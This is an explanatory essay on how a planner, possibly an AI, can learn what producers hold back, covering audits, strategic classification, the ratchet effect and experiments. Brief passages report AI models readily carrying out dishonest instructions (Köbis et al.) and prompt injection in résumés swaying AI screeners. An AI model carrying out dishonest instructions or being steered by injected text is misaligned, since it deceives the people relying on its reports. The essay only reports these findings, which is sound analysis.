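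Under the nine-tenths rule, A's manager could gain $1,800 by reporting a capacity of 80 instead of 100. Suppose the planner audits a share p of the factories that report 80, and an audit exposes a lie with probability q. A manager who is caught loses the $1,800 and pays a penalty F. Lying doesn't pay if the expected penalty is at least as large as the expected gain:

p × q × F ≥ (1 − p × q) × $1,800

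| Share of low reports audited | Chance that an audit exposes a lie | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | $1,800 |
| 50% | 50% | $5,400 |
| 10% | 100% | $16,200 |
| 10% | 50% | $34,200 |

The planner saves money by auditing rarely and threatening a large penalty, but few managers could pay a $34,200 penalty. If it can take at most $5,000 from a manager and each audit has only a 50% chance of exposing a lie, the planner has to audit 53% of the low reports to deter lying.

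These penalties assume that the manager gains from the lie for only one year. If the planner audits the report once and then keeps the target fixed for five years, the lie is worth about $7,400 to a manager who values each year's gain at 0.9 of the previous year's. The penalty in the last row would then have to rise to about $140,000. Soviet managers faced nothing close to this in ordinary times, when most proven cases of plan fraud ended in reassignment or less.

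Auditors also make mistakes. If they visit a tenth of honest factories and wrongly condemn one in 50 of those, one honest factory in 500 receives the full penalty. An honest manager who fears this may overstate the factory's capacity to avoid an audit.

The planner must also commit to auditing. If the threat of an audit stops everyone from lying, audits find nothing and the planner is tempted to stop paying for them. *Dynamic Monitoring* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) found that an inspector who also uses inspections to gather data has a lasting reason to continue, and that this reduces violations. But some audits should be random, because a planner that audits only where it found lies before learns nothing about everyone else. *Predictive Enforcement* (2024), by the same economists, showed that enforcement guided by past data can do as badly as enforcement without data if it ignores how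 its own searches produced the records.

### Audits when the planner can't use money

A planner that can't fine liars can still refuse to give them what they asked for. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, studied how to give one item to one of several people when checking each person's report costs money. The planner chooses a favourite and a threshold in advance. If everyone else reports a value below the threshold, the favourite gets the item and the planner checks nobody. Otherwise, the planner checks whoever reported the highest value and gives them the item only if the report was true.

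Suppose three departments want the same machine, the first is the favourite, and the threshold is $50,000. If the other two report values of $40,000 and $45,000, the favourite gets the machine unchecked. If either of them falsely claimed $60,000, the planner would check the claim and refuse it. The planner saves the cost of a check when it gives the machine to the favourite, but the favourite may value it at only $20,000.

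In Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, the planner awards a prize and learns afterwards whether the winner lied, but can impose only a limited penalty. With many applicants, it does best to shortlist everyone above a threshold and some of those below it, then choose a winner at random. Applicants below the threshold have less reason to lie if they might win honestly, and no one gains by claiming to be far above the threshold instead of just above it. With few applicants, the planner chooses the one with the highest claim but limits how high or low claims can be.

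### Sensors and satellites

Sensors make some checks cheap enough for a planner to run continuously. A satellite could have photographed the undeclared cotton fields in Uzbekistan, and a camera could have shown that some of Cheliabinsk's new apartment blocks had no roofs. An electricity meter can show that a factory reported to be working three shifts uses little power at night.

Researchers can also use satellite records of night-time light to check the growth figures of whole countries. In 2022 the economist Luis Martínez found that the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. He estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by as much as 35%, so true growth of 2% could be reported as 2.7%. The gap was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate. This is good evidence that autocracies tend to overstate growth, but light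 is too rough a measure of output to show that a particular country lied in a particular year.

Sensors are much better at exposing exaggerated output than hidden capacity. If a factory claims to have made 100 pumps but made only 80, its steel use, electricity use and deliveries will account for only 80. If it could make 100 but makes and reports 80, all three will match its report. A sensor on each machine would catch a crew that stops work early, but a crew that runs the machines slowly can say that the machines overheat at higher speeds. The planner then needs an engineer to test them. Once pay depends on a sensor's readings, people also have a reason to change what it records.

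### When more flags catch fewer people

AI can search all these data for signs of hidden capacity, but people often have to check what it finds. Suppose 100 of 1,000 factories are hiding capacity, and the planner's staff can investigate 120 cases a year. If the AI flags more than 120, the staff choose which of them to investigate at random.

| | Cautious system | Sensitive system |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding factories flagged | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
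| Honest factories flagged | 45 of 900 | 180 of 900 |
| Total flags | 105 | 270 |
| Flags investigated | 105 | 120 |
| Hiding factories caught | 60 | 40 |

The sensitive system flags more of the factories that are hiding capacity, but staff catch a third fewer of them when they use it. They would catch more if the system could rank its flags reliably, because they could then check the most suspicious factories first.

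Managers who are caught hiding capacity can also find a new way to hide it. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a similar problem between a regulator and a firm. When the regulator detects and punishes a harmful practice, the firm can pay to redesign it, and the regulator then has to detect the new version. Because penalties are limited, the firm may comply from the start, continue until the regulator recognises the practice, or keep redesigning it indefinitely.

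AI monitoring can stop a firm from replacing each practice that the regulator catches with a new one, but only if the regulator invests enough in monitoring. Below that threshold, more monitoring can increase the regulator's workload without reducing the harm, because the firm keeps redesigning its practices. The threshold rises if the firm can use AI to make redesigning cheaper. If people have to review the flags and there are too few reviewers, the false alarm rate matters as much as the power to detect violations.

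The model is about harmful conduct by regulated firms, but a factory manager could behave the same way. A's manager might hide finished pumps in a warehouse, then report working machines as under repair once an inspector finds the warehouse. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* distinguishes detection from recognition and argues that enforcement depends on how quickly an agency learns new patterns. A planner that has learned to spot hidden warehouses still needs to recognise that output stays at 80 whatever excuse the manager gives.

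### Can AI bring local knowledge to the centre?

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens Hayek's case for leaving decisions to people on the spot. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés for a chain. Each manager makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. How hard they try depends on what they expect to gain, which depends on who owns the cafés.

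In the model, a manager's effort becomes λ times as productive when headquarters runs both cafés together. A manager who owns a café could get a fraction α of the ordinary productivity without headquarters. Leaving out the terms that are the same in both cases, the manager's incentive is λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and 1/6 + α/2 if the manager owns one. Central ownership is therefore sure to be better if:

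λ > 1 + 3α

If the managers could get half the ordinary productivity alone, running the cafés together would have to make their effort more than 2.5 times as productive.

As long as only a manager can hold the local knowledge, headquarters gains nothing by owning a café it can't run without that manager, so managers should own the cafés. AI changes this if it can turn that knowledge into data headquarters can use. AI also lets headquarters handle more cafés at once. With 21 cafés and α at one half, λ has to exceed 4.65 if headquarters can handle only seven cafés, but only 1.55 if it can handle all 21.

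Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support this with examples from retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987 and later generated their orders centrally. These are good examples of local knowledge reaching the centre, but most of that knowledge was about what customers bought. Customers create that record by paying, and they have no reason to hide their preferences from Walmart.

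Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model leaves out the possibility that staff who know how to do more than they are doing will choose to keep quiet about it. In the model, local knowledge either stays with the manager or can move to headquarters. Managers who don't own their cafés may learn less about the neighbourhood, but they never decide how much of what they know to reveal. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention misaligned incentives only as one of several frictions that limit how much information a firm can process.

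This gap matters because they expect AI to learn some of its know-how by watching experts work. If A's workers have kept output at 80 pumps for years, an AI system that learns from them will learn how to make 80 pumps. It might find a faster method by studying the machines, but it would be discovering that method itself rather than learning what the workers know.

### The teaching timetable

Fernández-Villaverde argues that planners' main obstacle is that people have no incentive to reveal what they know, and that machine learning can't change this. His example is his own economics department at the University of Pennsylvania, which has about 32 teachers. Working out the best timetable from their requests takes a couple of hours with a spreadsheet, but he has no reason to make an honest request. He might not much mind teaching a large class on a new topic, which would be good for the students,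 but he would get no extra pay for it, so he asks for a small class on an old one.

The department could instead ask teachers what they would charge for each course. A teacher would then ask for more money to teach any course he thought his colleagues disliked. He could even mislead the department about his tastes from the day he was hired. On this argument, no algorithm could solve the problem, however much data the department collected from apps its staff and students use.

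That conclusion is too strong given what current AI can do. A university could have a model review recordings of his lectures, compare his students' later results, and read his papers to see whether he already knows the new topic. This would partly solve another problem he raises, that the university can't properly judge how well he teaches. It would also make it harder for him to claim he isn't qualified.

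But no recording would show how much he minds teaching the large class. The university could try to infer this from his past choices, although he would know it was watching and could choose accordingly. It would also have no data on a course he could design but hasn't. His argument therefore still holds for willingness and new ideas, but much less for skill and quality.

Another of his objections is weaker now than it was in 2020, when he wrote that a complex neural network needs about ten million labelled examples to learn properly, which few planners have. Current models can learn many new tasks from a handful of examples because they have already trained on so much other data.

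Fernández-Villaverde's solution is to rely on markets, which pay people for acting on what they know, but he concedes that a single department has too few people for a proper market. He accepts that a rule might exist that makes honest requests worthwhile, but expects it to be too complicated to use for anything larger than a timetable. Many AI planners will work inside organisations that also have too few people for a proper market, so they will have to choose between menus, audits and comparisons, all of which are imperfect.

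### Other objections to planning with AI

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that AI would struggle to plan even if everyone were honest, because it can't get enough data to predict complex systems. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* describes one of his examples. In it, 160 teams used machine learning to predict what would happen to families with unmarried parents, and they did only slightly better than chance despite having unusually rich data. Their methods were older than today's large models, but better methods can't supply facts that nobody recorded.

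This is a stronger objection to planning people's lives than to planning pump production. A factory's output depends on fewer things, and a planner with many factories can often manage with a good estimate of the total. Sunstein also accepts that AI may be able to give accurate probability ranges. Such a range is enough for a planner to decide how many spare pumps to keep, but not to prove that A's manager is lying.

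In Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu also questions what a planner would do with good information. He argues that Stalin knew enough about Ukraine in the early 1930s to avoid the famine there, but used that knowledge to take as much grain as possible. The people who run or program an AI planner may also have reasons to distort its data or goals. Better inference would make such a planner more dangerous to the people it observes and give them another reason to hide what they have.

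### What stays hidden until someone acts

Acemoglu also points out that Hayek was concerned with how people create information as well as how they collect it. A designer can sort the facts a planner needs by what it would take to learn them.

| How the planner can learn it | Examples | Best tool |
|---|---|---|
| From records and sensors | Pumps delivered, electricity used, land planted, goods sold | Measurement |
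| By paying for a check | A machine's top speed, stock in a locked store, whether old machines really waste steel | Audits |
| Only when someone acts | How much overtime a crew will accept, what a manager would do for a higher bonus, whether an untried improvement works | Rewards that make the action worthwhile |

With AI and cheap sensors, planners can routinely measure some things that they once needed an audit to learn. A planner once had to send an inspector to check the claim that A's old machines waste steel, but could now have the scrap weighed automatically as it leaves the factory.

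These methods help much less with an improvement that nobody has tried. In the example of the five-year target, A's manager knew that effort worth $2,500 would add ten pumps a year. If the manager instead thinks the idea has only an even chance of working, an audit can't reveal whether it will, because the manager doesn't know either. At $100 a pump, the attempt is worth only $500 a year on average. Even ignoring interest, the planner would have to leave the target unchanged for more than five years to give the manager a reason to try it.

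## Learning from data that people have an interest in shaping

A trained model estimates its rule from past records, so the Lucas critique applies to it. If it learns that teams with long queues of computing jobs need more machine time, and then allocates time by queue length, some teams will lengthen their queues and queue length will become a weaker sign of need.

Governments already use such models to make decisions about money. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) describes how Kenya's Social Health Authority asks people dozens of questions about how they live and what they own, predicts their income from the answers, and uses the prediction to set their health insurance payments. A household that leaves something out may therefore pay less.

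*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites two examples of data manipulation in other settings. In an Indonesian experiment, a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula for deciding who qualified for a welfare programme, and the manipulation that followed was worth 7% of the national health and social security budget.

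### How a good predictor loses its value

Suppose four teams share a computing cluster. Two need 100 hours and two need 200. In the past, each team queued one job for every 10 hours it needed, so the planner's model learns to allocate 10 hours per queued job.

One team in each pair can split its jobs into smaller ones. Each further split takes more effort than the last, so these teams add one extra job for every hour that a job earns them. At 10 hours per job, they add 10 jobs.

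| Team | Hours needed | Jobs queued before | Jobs queued after | Hours received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, can't split jobs | 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Small, splits jobs | 100 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Large, can't split jobs | 200 | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| Large, splits jobs | 200 | 20 | 30 | 300 |

The model fit the past data perfectly, but now a queue of 20 jobs could belong to a team that needs 100 hours or one that needs 200. Its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 71 hours. If the planner ignored the queues and gave every team 150 hours, the error would be 50.

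The damage occurs because some teams can split their jobs more easily than others. If each of the four teams had added ten jobs, the planner could have recovered the true needs by subtracting ten from each queue.

The usual remedy is to retrain the model on the new data. The planner fits a straight line to the inflated queues, the teams respond to the new rule, and the planner fits another line.

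| Rule | Hours per job | Typical error once teams respond |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 71 hours |
| First retraining | 5 | 31 hours |
| Second retraining | 8 | 36 hours |
| Third retraining | 6.1 | 28 hours |
| Where retraining settles | 6.8 | 28 hours |
| Best rule that allows for splitting | 5.9 | 27 hours |

The second retraining made the rule worse. The first had cut the reward for splitting, so teams split less and the queues looked trustworthy again. The second therefore led the planner to put more weight on the queues, which brought the splitting back.

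Retraining doesn't always settle down as it does in this example. In a simulation in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), the rule kept swinging between high and low weights on the behaviour that was easiest to fake. Each version looked accurate on the data it was trained on but failed when people responded to it. A planner that checks its model only against past records would miss this failure.

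### Strategic classification and performative prediction

Computer scientists began to study this problem formally in the 2000s. In 2011 Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer worked out how to train a classifier, such as a spam filter, on the assumption that opponents will make their best response to it. Moritz Hardt and colleagues gave the field its name, strategic classification, in a 2016 paper. In their model, the planner announces a rule for accepting or rejecting people, who then change their recorded features if acceptance is worth more to them than what they give up to make the change.

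Suppose a planner wants to give a new machine to every team with a true readiness score of at least 60. Each team is willing to exaggerate its score by up to 10 points to get one. If the pass mark is 60, every team with a true score of 50 or more gets a machine. If the planner raises the pass mark to 70, only teams with a true score of 60 or more can reach it.

The higher pass mark selects the right teams, but a team with a true score of 60 now has to exaggerate by 10 points to get its machine. Researchers call the average effort or expense this imposes on deserving people the social burden. A deserving team that reports honestly gets no machine.

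Performative prediction, a broader idea that Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, covers any prediction that changes what it predicts, even if nobody is trying to cheat. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest road. If enough drivers follow the advice, they create a traffic jam there. In this theory, a rule is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, and optimal if it does best after everyone has responded. In the computing example, 6.8 hours per job is stable and 5.9 is optimal, so a planner that only retrains will not find the optimal rule.

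A pilot project may not reveal the problem. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask what a planner can learn from a sample of people who react to its predictions. Their example is a job centre in Bavaria that predicts who will stay unemployed for a long time and sends those people on training courses. If the courses work, the people find jobs sooner and the predictions look wrong.

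In the worst case, people in the pilot behave in ways that confirm the model's predictions, while the wider population does the opposite. Rodemann and colleagues proved limits on how large the resulting error can be, and illustrated them with German employment records from 1975 to 2017. These limits become looser as more people change their behaviour in response to the model, so a planner that intervenes more has less certain estimates of how people will behave.

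### Whether to keep the rule secret

If a planner hides its rule to prevent manipulation, people will guess what the rule is. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) model people who see only past rules, as applicants do when universities publish last year's cut-off scores. They find that secrecy can greatly increase the number of mistakes a planner makes while it learns.

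This happens partly because people who know the rule and can't meet it have no reason to change anything, so the planner receives their true features. People who are guessing may change their features without benefit, which makes the data less accurate. In the worst case, the number of mistakes rises by a factor of up to 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how much weight people still give to older rules. For example, the factor is 10 when γ is 0.9. In other cases, the factor is the number of different true profiles that people can make look the same. These are worst-case results for planners that don't randomise, so they don't show that secrecy usually leads to more mistakes.

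A planner can also reveal only part of its rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) gives the example of a firm that announces that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, without saying which. Applicants who are good at only one can't be sure of passing unless they prepare for both. If that is too much work, they don't do it, and applicants who were already good at both have an advantage.

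Hikri and Rosenfeld found that an intermediate amount of ambiguity gives the best results. With the right amount, the rule can be more accurate than if nobody had responded to it. But they tested this on simulated people who make an effort only if it guarantees success under every possible version of the rule, and real applicants may gamble on one topic. For a fixed rule, more ambiguity can increase but never reduce the effort deserving people need to make sure they pass.

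### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested a rule designed to withstand manipulation on 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. Lenders there often use data from people's phones to decide how much to lend them, and borrowers have learned to manipulate these decisions. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm and took $30,000 in a day.

The researchers built an app that recorded over 1,000 features of how people used their phones, such as how many calls they made, and set them a paid challenge each week. In some weeks it paid people the same amount whatever they did, which showed their normal behaviour. In others it rewarded a single behaviour, for example with 12 shillings (about 12 cents) for each incoming call, which showed how easily people could change that behaviour. Sending more texts was much easier than making more calls, and people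 who described themselves as good with technology found it slightly easier to change their behaviour.

The researchers then trained two kinds of rule to predict characteristics such as income and intelligence. The standard rule used the weights that predicted best in normal weeks. The robust rule used the weights that would predict best after people had responded to it, based on estimates of how hard each behavior was to manipulate. For income, the standard rule deducted about 0.4 cents for each text sent, and the robust rule only 0.1 cents. Both paid 0.5 to 0.6 cents for each call made, which was harder to fake than a text.

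In the final stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high earners. Some people saw only the goal, while others also saw the formula and had a calculator to work out their reward. People in focus groups had trouble with decimals, so the app showed rounded formulas such as "3 Ksh per 10 text messages sent" (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026, appendix).

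| Rule | What people knew | Typical error in payment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Goal only | $3.78 |
| Standard | Goal and formula | $4.64 |
| Robust | Goal only | $3.71 |
| Robust | Goal and formula | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard formula increased its error by 23%. Switching to the robust rule and publishing that increased the error by only 9.3%. The researchers' model had predicted 9.8%, so a planner may be able to estimate how much error openness will add before it publishes anything.

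This is good evidence that planners can design for manipulation in advance, but the setting was easy in some ways. The rewards were at most about $10, and people would try much harder to game a rule that set their salary. Even without manipulation, the phone data explained only about 3% of the variation in income. The difference between the two published rules was statistically significant across all the characteristics, but not for income alone.

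The approach also assumes that changing the behaviour doesn't change the characteristic the planner cares about. This holds when people send texts to look rich, but not when a factory services its machines more often because the planner rewards maintenance, which the planner may want to encourage.

### Patient buyers and a learning seller

The people in the Kenyan experiment responded to that week's rule. Someone who deals with the same planner for years can also behave in ways that mislead it about which rule to use next. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies this in online advertising, where a seller may offer the same buyer thousands of slots a day.

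One of their algorithms starts with a high price, cuts it by a fixed percentage each time the buyer refuses, and leaves it unchanged after a sale. Suppose each slot is worth $100 to the buyer and the first price is $100. An impatient buyer accepts almost at once, but a patient one keeps refusing because each refusal lowers the price of every later slot. The table shows the price at which the buyer starts to accept if the sales go on indefinitely.

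| Value of the next sale relative to this one | Price with 10% cuts | Price with 1% cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $90 | $99 |
| 0.9 | $48 | $91 |
| 0.99 | $9 | $50 |

This is an algorithmic version of the ratchet effect, in which refusing an offer takes the place of producing less. A seller that learns more slowly gives buyers less reason to hide what they would pay, but it also takes longer to find the right price for an honest buyer. If the seller cuts its price by 1% after each refusal, an honest buyer who values the slot at $20 would refuse more than 160 times before the first sale.

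The usual measure of a learning algorithm's performance would not reveal the deception, because it compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned given what the buyer accepted. If the buyer refused everything above $9, $9 looks like the best price and the algorithm appears to have done well. Amin and colleagues instead measure strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer.

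"Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers" proves that no algorithm can keep strategic regret low if the buyer is patient enough. The seller's loss is at least proportional to the buyer's horizon, which is the sum of the weights the buyer puts on all the sales. If the buyer weights each sale at 0.99 times the one before, that sum approaches 100 as the number of sales grows. If the buyer values all sales equally, the loss grows in proportion to the number of sales.

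Advertisers are often impatient, because an advert is worth most just after someone has looked at the product. A hospital department that expects to deal with the same planner for 20 years has much more to gain by misleading it.

A seller can reduce the problem by separating learning from selling. Amin and colleagues' second algorithm tests each possible price for a while, then charges the best one for a fixed period. The buyer has no reason to lie during that period, since its answers don't affect later prices. Lying during the tests means giving up good purchases, so the buyer loses more by lying when the tests are longer. An AI planner could similarly announce which weeks it will use to update its targets and ignore the results from the others. But producers would have to believe that it ignored them, and they could still hold back during the test weeks.

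### When closer monitoring teaches the planner less

More precise data can also make manipulation worse. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) models an investor who funds a startup without knowing whether the business is viable. A viable startup's reported figures tend to rise. An unviable one can match them only by spending money to inflate its own figures, for instance through special promotions. The investor sees the figures with some random noise and occasionally gets a chance to pull out.

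If the figures were pure noise, the investor would learn nothing. If they were almost exact and the investor could pull out quickly, an unviable startup would soon be exposed unless it inflated them. It would therefore inflate them nearly all the time, and the investor would again learn almost nothing useful. The investor does better with moderately noisy figures, because the startup then sometimes decides that inflating them isn't worth it.

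Making the investor wait before acting sometimes helps for the same reason. If chances to pull out are rare enough, the startup has less reason to inflate its figures, so more precise figures become useful. An AI planner that reads a team's results every hour and can cut the team's budget the same day may therefore learn less than one that decides on the budget once a quarter.

The model also predicts when manipulation will be worst. In one worked example, the unviable startup doesn't inflate its figures while the investor puts the chance that it is unviable below about 20%. It inflates them most when that estimate is 57%, the point at which the investor would pull out, and gives up at 63%. Expected performance can therefore improve just before the investor withdraws. A planner should check a struggling team's figures before trusting a sudden recovery.

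When both sides are very patient, the startup inflates its figures almost constantly and the investor learns nothing useful from them. Ekmekci and colleagues call this a strong form of the ratchet effect, because the investor can't commit itself.

### Reporting to a machine, and through one

These models assume that people lie whenever lying benefits them. In practice many don't, partly because they would feel bad or worry about what others would think. People may feel these restraints less when they report to an AI planner.

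In *Honesty in the Digital Age* (2022), Alain Cohn, Tobias Gesche and Michel Maréchal tested whether people report less honestly to a machine than to a person. Participants tossed coins in private and were paid according to the results they reported. They cheated about three times as much when they reported to a machine, and giving the machine human features made no difference. People inclined to cheat preferred the machine when they could choose. An organisation that replaces a manager with an online form may therefore get less honest reports, even if the rewards stay the same.

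People may also cheat more when an AI system does the reporting for them. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). In one task, participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When a machine reported for them and they chose how much it should prioritize profit over accuracy, only 12% to 16% were honest. They didn't have to tell the machine to lie, which may have made the cheating easier to accept.

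Köbis and colleagues also found that AI models were much more likely than people to carry out plainly dishonest instructions. Explicitly banning cheating in the specific task reduced this more than general reminders to behave ethically did. Newer models may behave differently, and participants in both sets of experiments were playing for small sums. An employee who faces the same colleagues every day may be more careful.

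AI also makes it easy to write a persuasive report, so readers learn less about the writer from good writing. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) cites work by Galdin and Silbert on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Before AI tools, a carefully tailored application was a sign of an able worker because it took effort. Using a simulation based on their data, Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers hire the most able workers 19% less often when they can no longer use applications to identify them.

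*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* found that AI evaluators prefer some models' writing regardless of how good the candidate is. A department could likewise get more money from an AI planner just because it wrote its request with a model whose writing the planner prefers.

Some applicants go further and add text meant to sway the AI reader. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested self-promotional passages that contained no new qualifications. The passages reliably improved a candidate's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them added such text. When many did, the advantage disappeared, as it did with the inflated requests for steel.

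A planner can protect itself by basing its decisions on choices with real consequences instead of descriptions. If a factory has to choose from a menu of targets and rewards, it doesn't matter how well its AI assistant writes. The assistant may help, because it can work out that the honest choice pays best. A good assistant could have corrected the mistaken orders in the experiments on the uniform rule. But under a badly designed rule, an assistant would be just as good at finding the most profitable lie.

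### Do workers hide what AI lets them do?

An employee who uses AI to finish a day's work by lunchtime has the same reason to keep quiet as a capable factory manager. Surveys suggest that many people hide their use of AI. In a 2025 study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 57% of employees said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own. In a survey the same year by the software company Ivanti, about a third of those who used AI at work said they kept it secret from their employer. Their reasons included enjoying a secret advantage and fearing their job might be cut.

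These surveys are weak evidence of hidden capacity. Someone who saved no time by using AI may still hide that they used it, because it is against the rules or because they think it makes them look lazy. People may also underreport behaviour they are embarrassed about, even in an anonymous survey.

Studies of behaviour show that people act differently depending on who is watching. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, a 2025 field experiment, David Almog hired 450 remote workers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. The workers followed the recommendations less often, and sorted less accurately, when someone who could affect their chances of further work would see how much they had relied on the AI. This shows that workers will give up some accuracy to avoid looking dependent on AI, but not that they hide the time it saves them.

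Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard came closer to measuring saved time in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), which combined surveys of Danish workers with official records. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, but the records showed no noticeable effect on their earnings or hours. Some workers may have kept the saved time for themselves, spent it on other tasks, or overestimated it.

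Withheld know-how is harder to measure, because a worker who keeps a method secret leaves no record of it. The incentive to keep one secret is clear from *Generative AI at Work*, a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of more than 5,000 customer-support workers. An AI assistant that had learned from past conversations, especially those of the best workers, raised productivity by about 15% on average. Inexperienced workers gained most, while the best workers gained little, even though the assistant was spreading their methods to everyone else. A top worker who understood this would have had a reason to hold methods back, but the study did not test whether any did.

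Suppose an analyst finds a way to write a weekly report with AI in four hours instead of ten. If she tells the planner, it gives her six more hours of work. If she says nothing, she has six spare hours but must spend them looking busy, so each is worth only a third as much to her as an hour off. She will reveal the method only if the planner lets her take at least two of the six hours off. The planner would still gain up to four hours a week from her, and more if it taught the method to her colleagues. But it would have to keep giving her the two hours off for as long as she could have kept the secret.

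## Testing whether targets make people hold back

An analyst who hides six spare hours a week leaves no record of them, so a planner can't directly measure what people hold back. It has to compare the output of people whose targets rise after good work with the output of similar people whose targets don't.

### Why a rising target proves little

The obvious test is whether targets go up after good results. In many firms they do, but a target can rise without becoming harder to meet. Suppose factory A has a good year because it installed a new machine, and factory B has one because it received an unusually good delivery of steel.

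| | Target this year | Pumps made | Target next year | Pumps expected next year with normal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (new machine) | 80 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| B (lucky steel) | 50 | 60 | 55 | 50 |

A's target rises by 15 pumps but is still 5 below the factory's expected output, so its manager has an easier year ahead. B's target rises by only 5 pumps but is now 5 above its expected output. A planner that looked only at the targets would wrongly conclude that A was under more pressure.

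Results that stay close to target are also weak evidence of holding back. A factory that delivers 101% of its target every year may be hiding capacity, or the planner may be good at forecasting.

*The Ratchet Effect* (Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2024) uses a model of repeated target-setting to show that earlier tests can find a ratchet effect where none exists. The paper instead tests how past performance affects the year-to-year change in how difficult managers think their targets are. Managers who do well have a reason to hold back if they then find their targets harder than before, but not if they find them easier, no matter how much the targets have risen.

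Matějka and colleagues applied the test to nine annual surveys of senior managers from 2011 to 2019. Targets rose after good performance, but managers who had done well tended to find their next target easier to meet, so the researchers rejected the ratchet effect for this group. The pattern was stronger where successful managers knew more than others about future performance and where long-term commitments were more credible. This is consistent with firms letting capable managers keep some information rent.

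LSE Accounting's *Target Ratcheting* describes a survey of 666 organisations that reached a similar conclusion, but found that firms adjusted targets differently depending on how profitable a manager's unit was. When managers in highly profitable units missed a target, their firms commonly lowered the next one. In less profitable units, firms raised targets after good years and rarely lowered them after bad ones. An average over a whole organisation could therefore hide a ratchet that affects only its less profitable units.

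Both surveys relied on what managers told researchers who had no power over their targets. An AI planner couldn't use this method by asking its own producers how hard their targets are, because anyone who expected the answer to affect next year's target would say the current one was very hard. An outside body would have to ask the question and give the planner only averages. Even then, a manager might feel optimistic after a good year and underestimate how hard the next target is.

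### What laboratory experiments have found

In a laboratory, researchers can assign people a capacity or measure it, so they can see more directly whether anyone is holding back. Early experiments gave mixed results. In a 1998 experiment by Chaudhuri, most of the capable players revealed their capacity at once. But the players acting as planners rarely raised the quota afterwards, so the capable players lost little by doing so.

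Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, asked Chinese students, and managers who had dealt with this situation in their jobs, to play firms and planners. In the first period, players running capable firms tended to produce less than the amount that would have earned them the most in a one-period game. But players learned to imitate weak firms only gradually, and some never did. Raising the stakes fivefold made more people play strategically from the start. Describing the game in terms of planners and managers had the same effect, but only on the real managers. A short trial with newcomers may therefore miss a ratchet effect that experienced staff would produce.

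Charness, Kuhn and Villeval tested in 2011 whether competition stops workers from hiding their ability. A worker chose high or low output, and the firm then chose whether to charge them a high or low fee. Many capable workers chose low output to avoid the high fee. When the researchers made firms compete for workers, or workers compete for firms, the ratchet effect almost disappeared. This supports the theory that outside offers can replace a planner's promise.

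In *The effects of pay schemes and ratchets on budgetary slack and performance*, Chow, Cooper and Haddad studied bonus rules and ratchets together in an experiment that ran over several periods. Accountants use "budgetary slack" to mean a hidden reserve in a budget.

Later researchers replaced these games with real work. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, had participants in Texas stuff and seal envelopes for a university fundraising campaign. They worked for two ten-minute periods and earned 20 cents per envelope in the first. One set of participants kept that rate in the second period, to measure how much people could do. In another set, anyone who completed more than 29 envelopes in the first period earned only 10 cents each in the second. Others worked in groups of seven, and the rate fell for the whole group if four or more members exceeded 29. Some of these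 groups could talk in private for three minutes beforehand.

| What could reduce the later rate | Participants | Average envelopes, first period | Completed 29 or fewer | Completed exactly 28 or 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42 | 34.6 | 24% | 2% |
| The person's own output | 45 | 29.4 | 71% | 36% |
| The group's output, no talking | 42 | 33.5 | 29% | 10% |
| The group's output, after talking | 49 | 31.7 | 53% | 37% |

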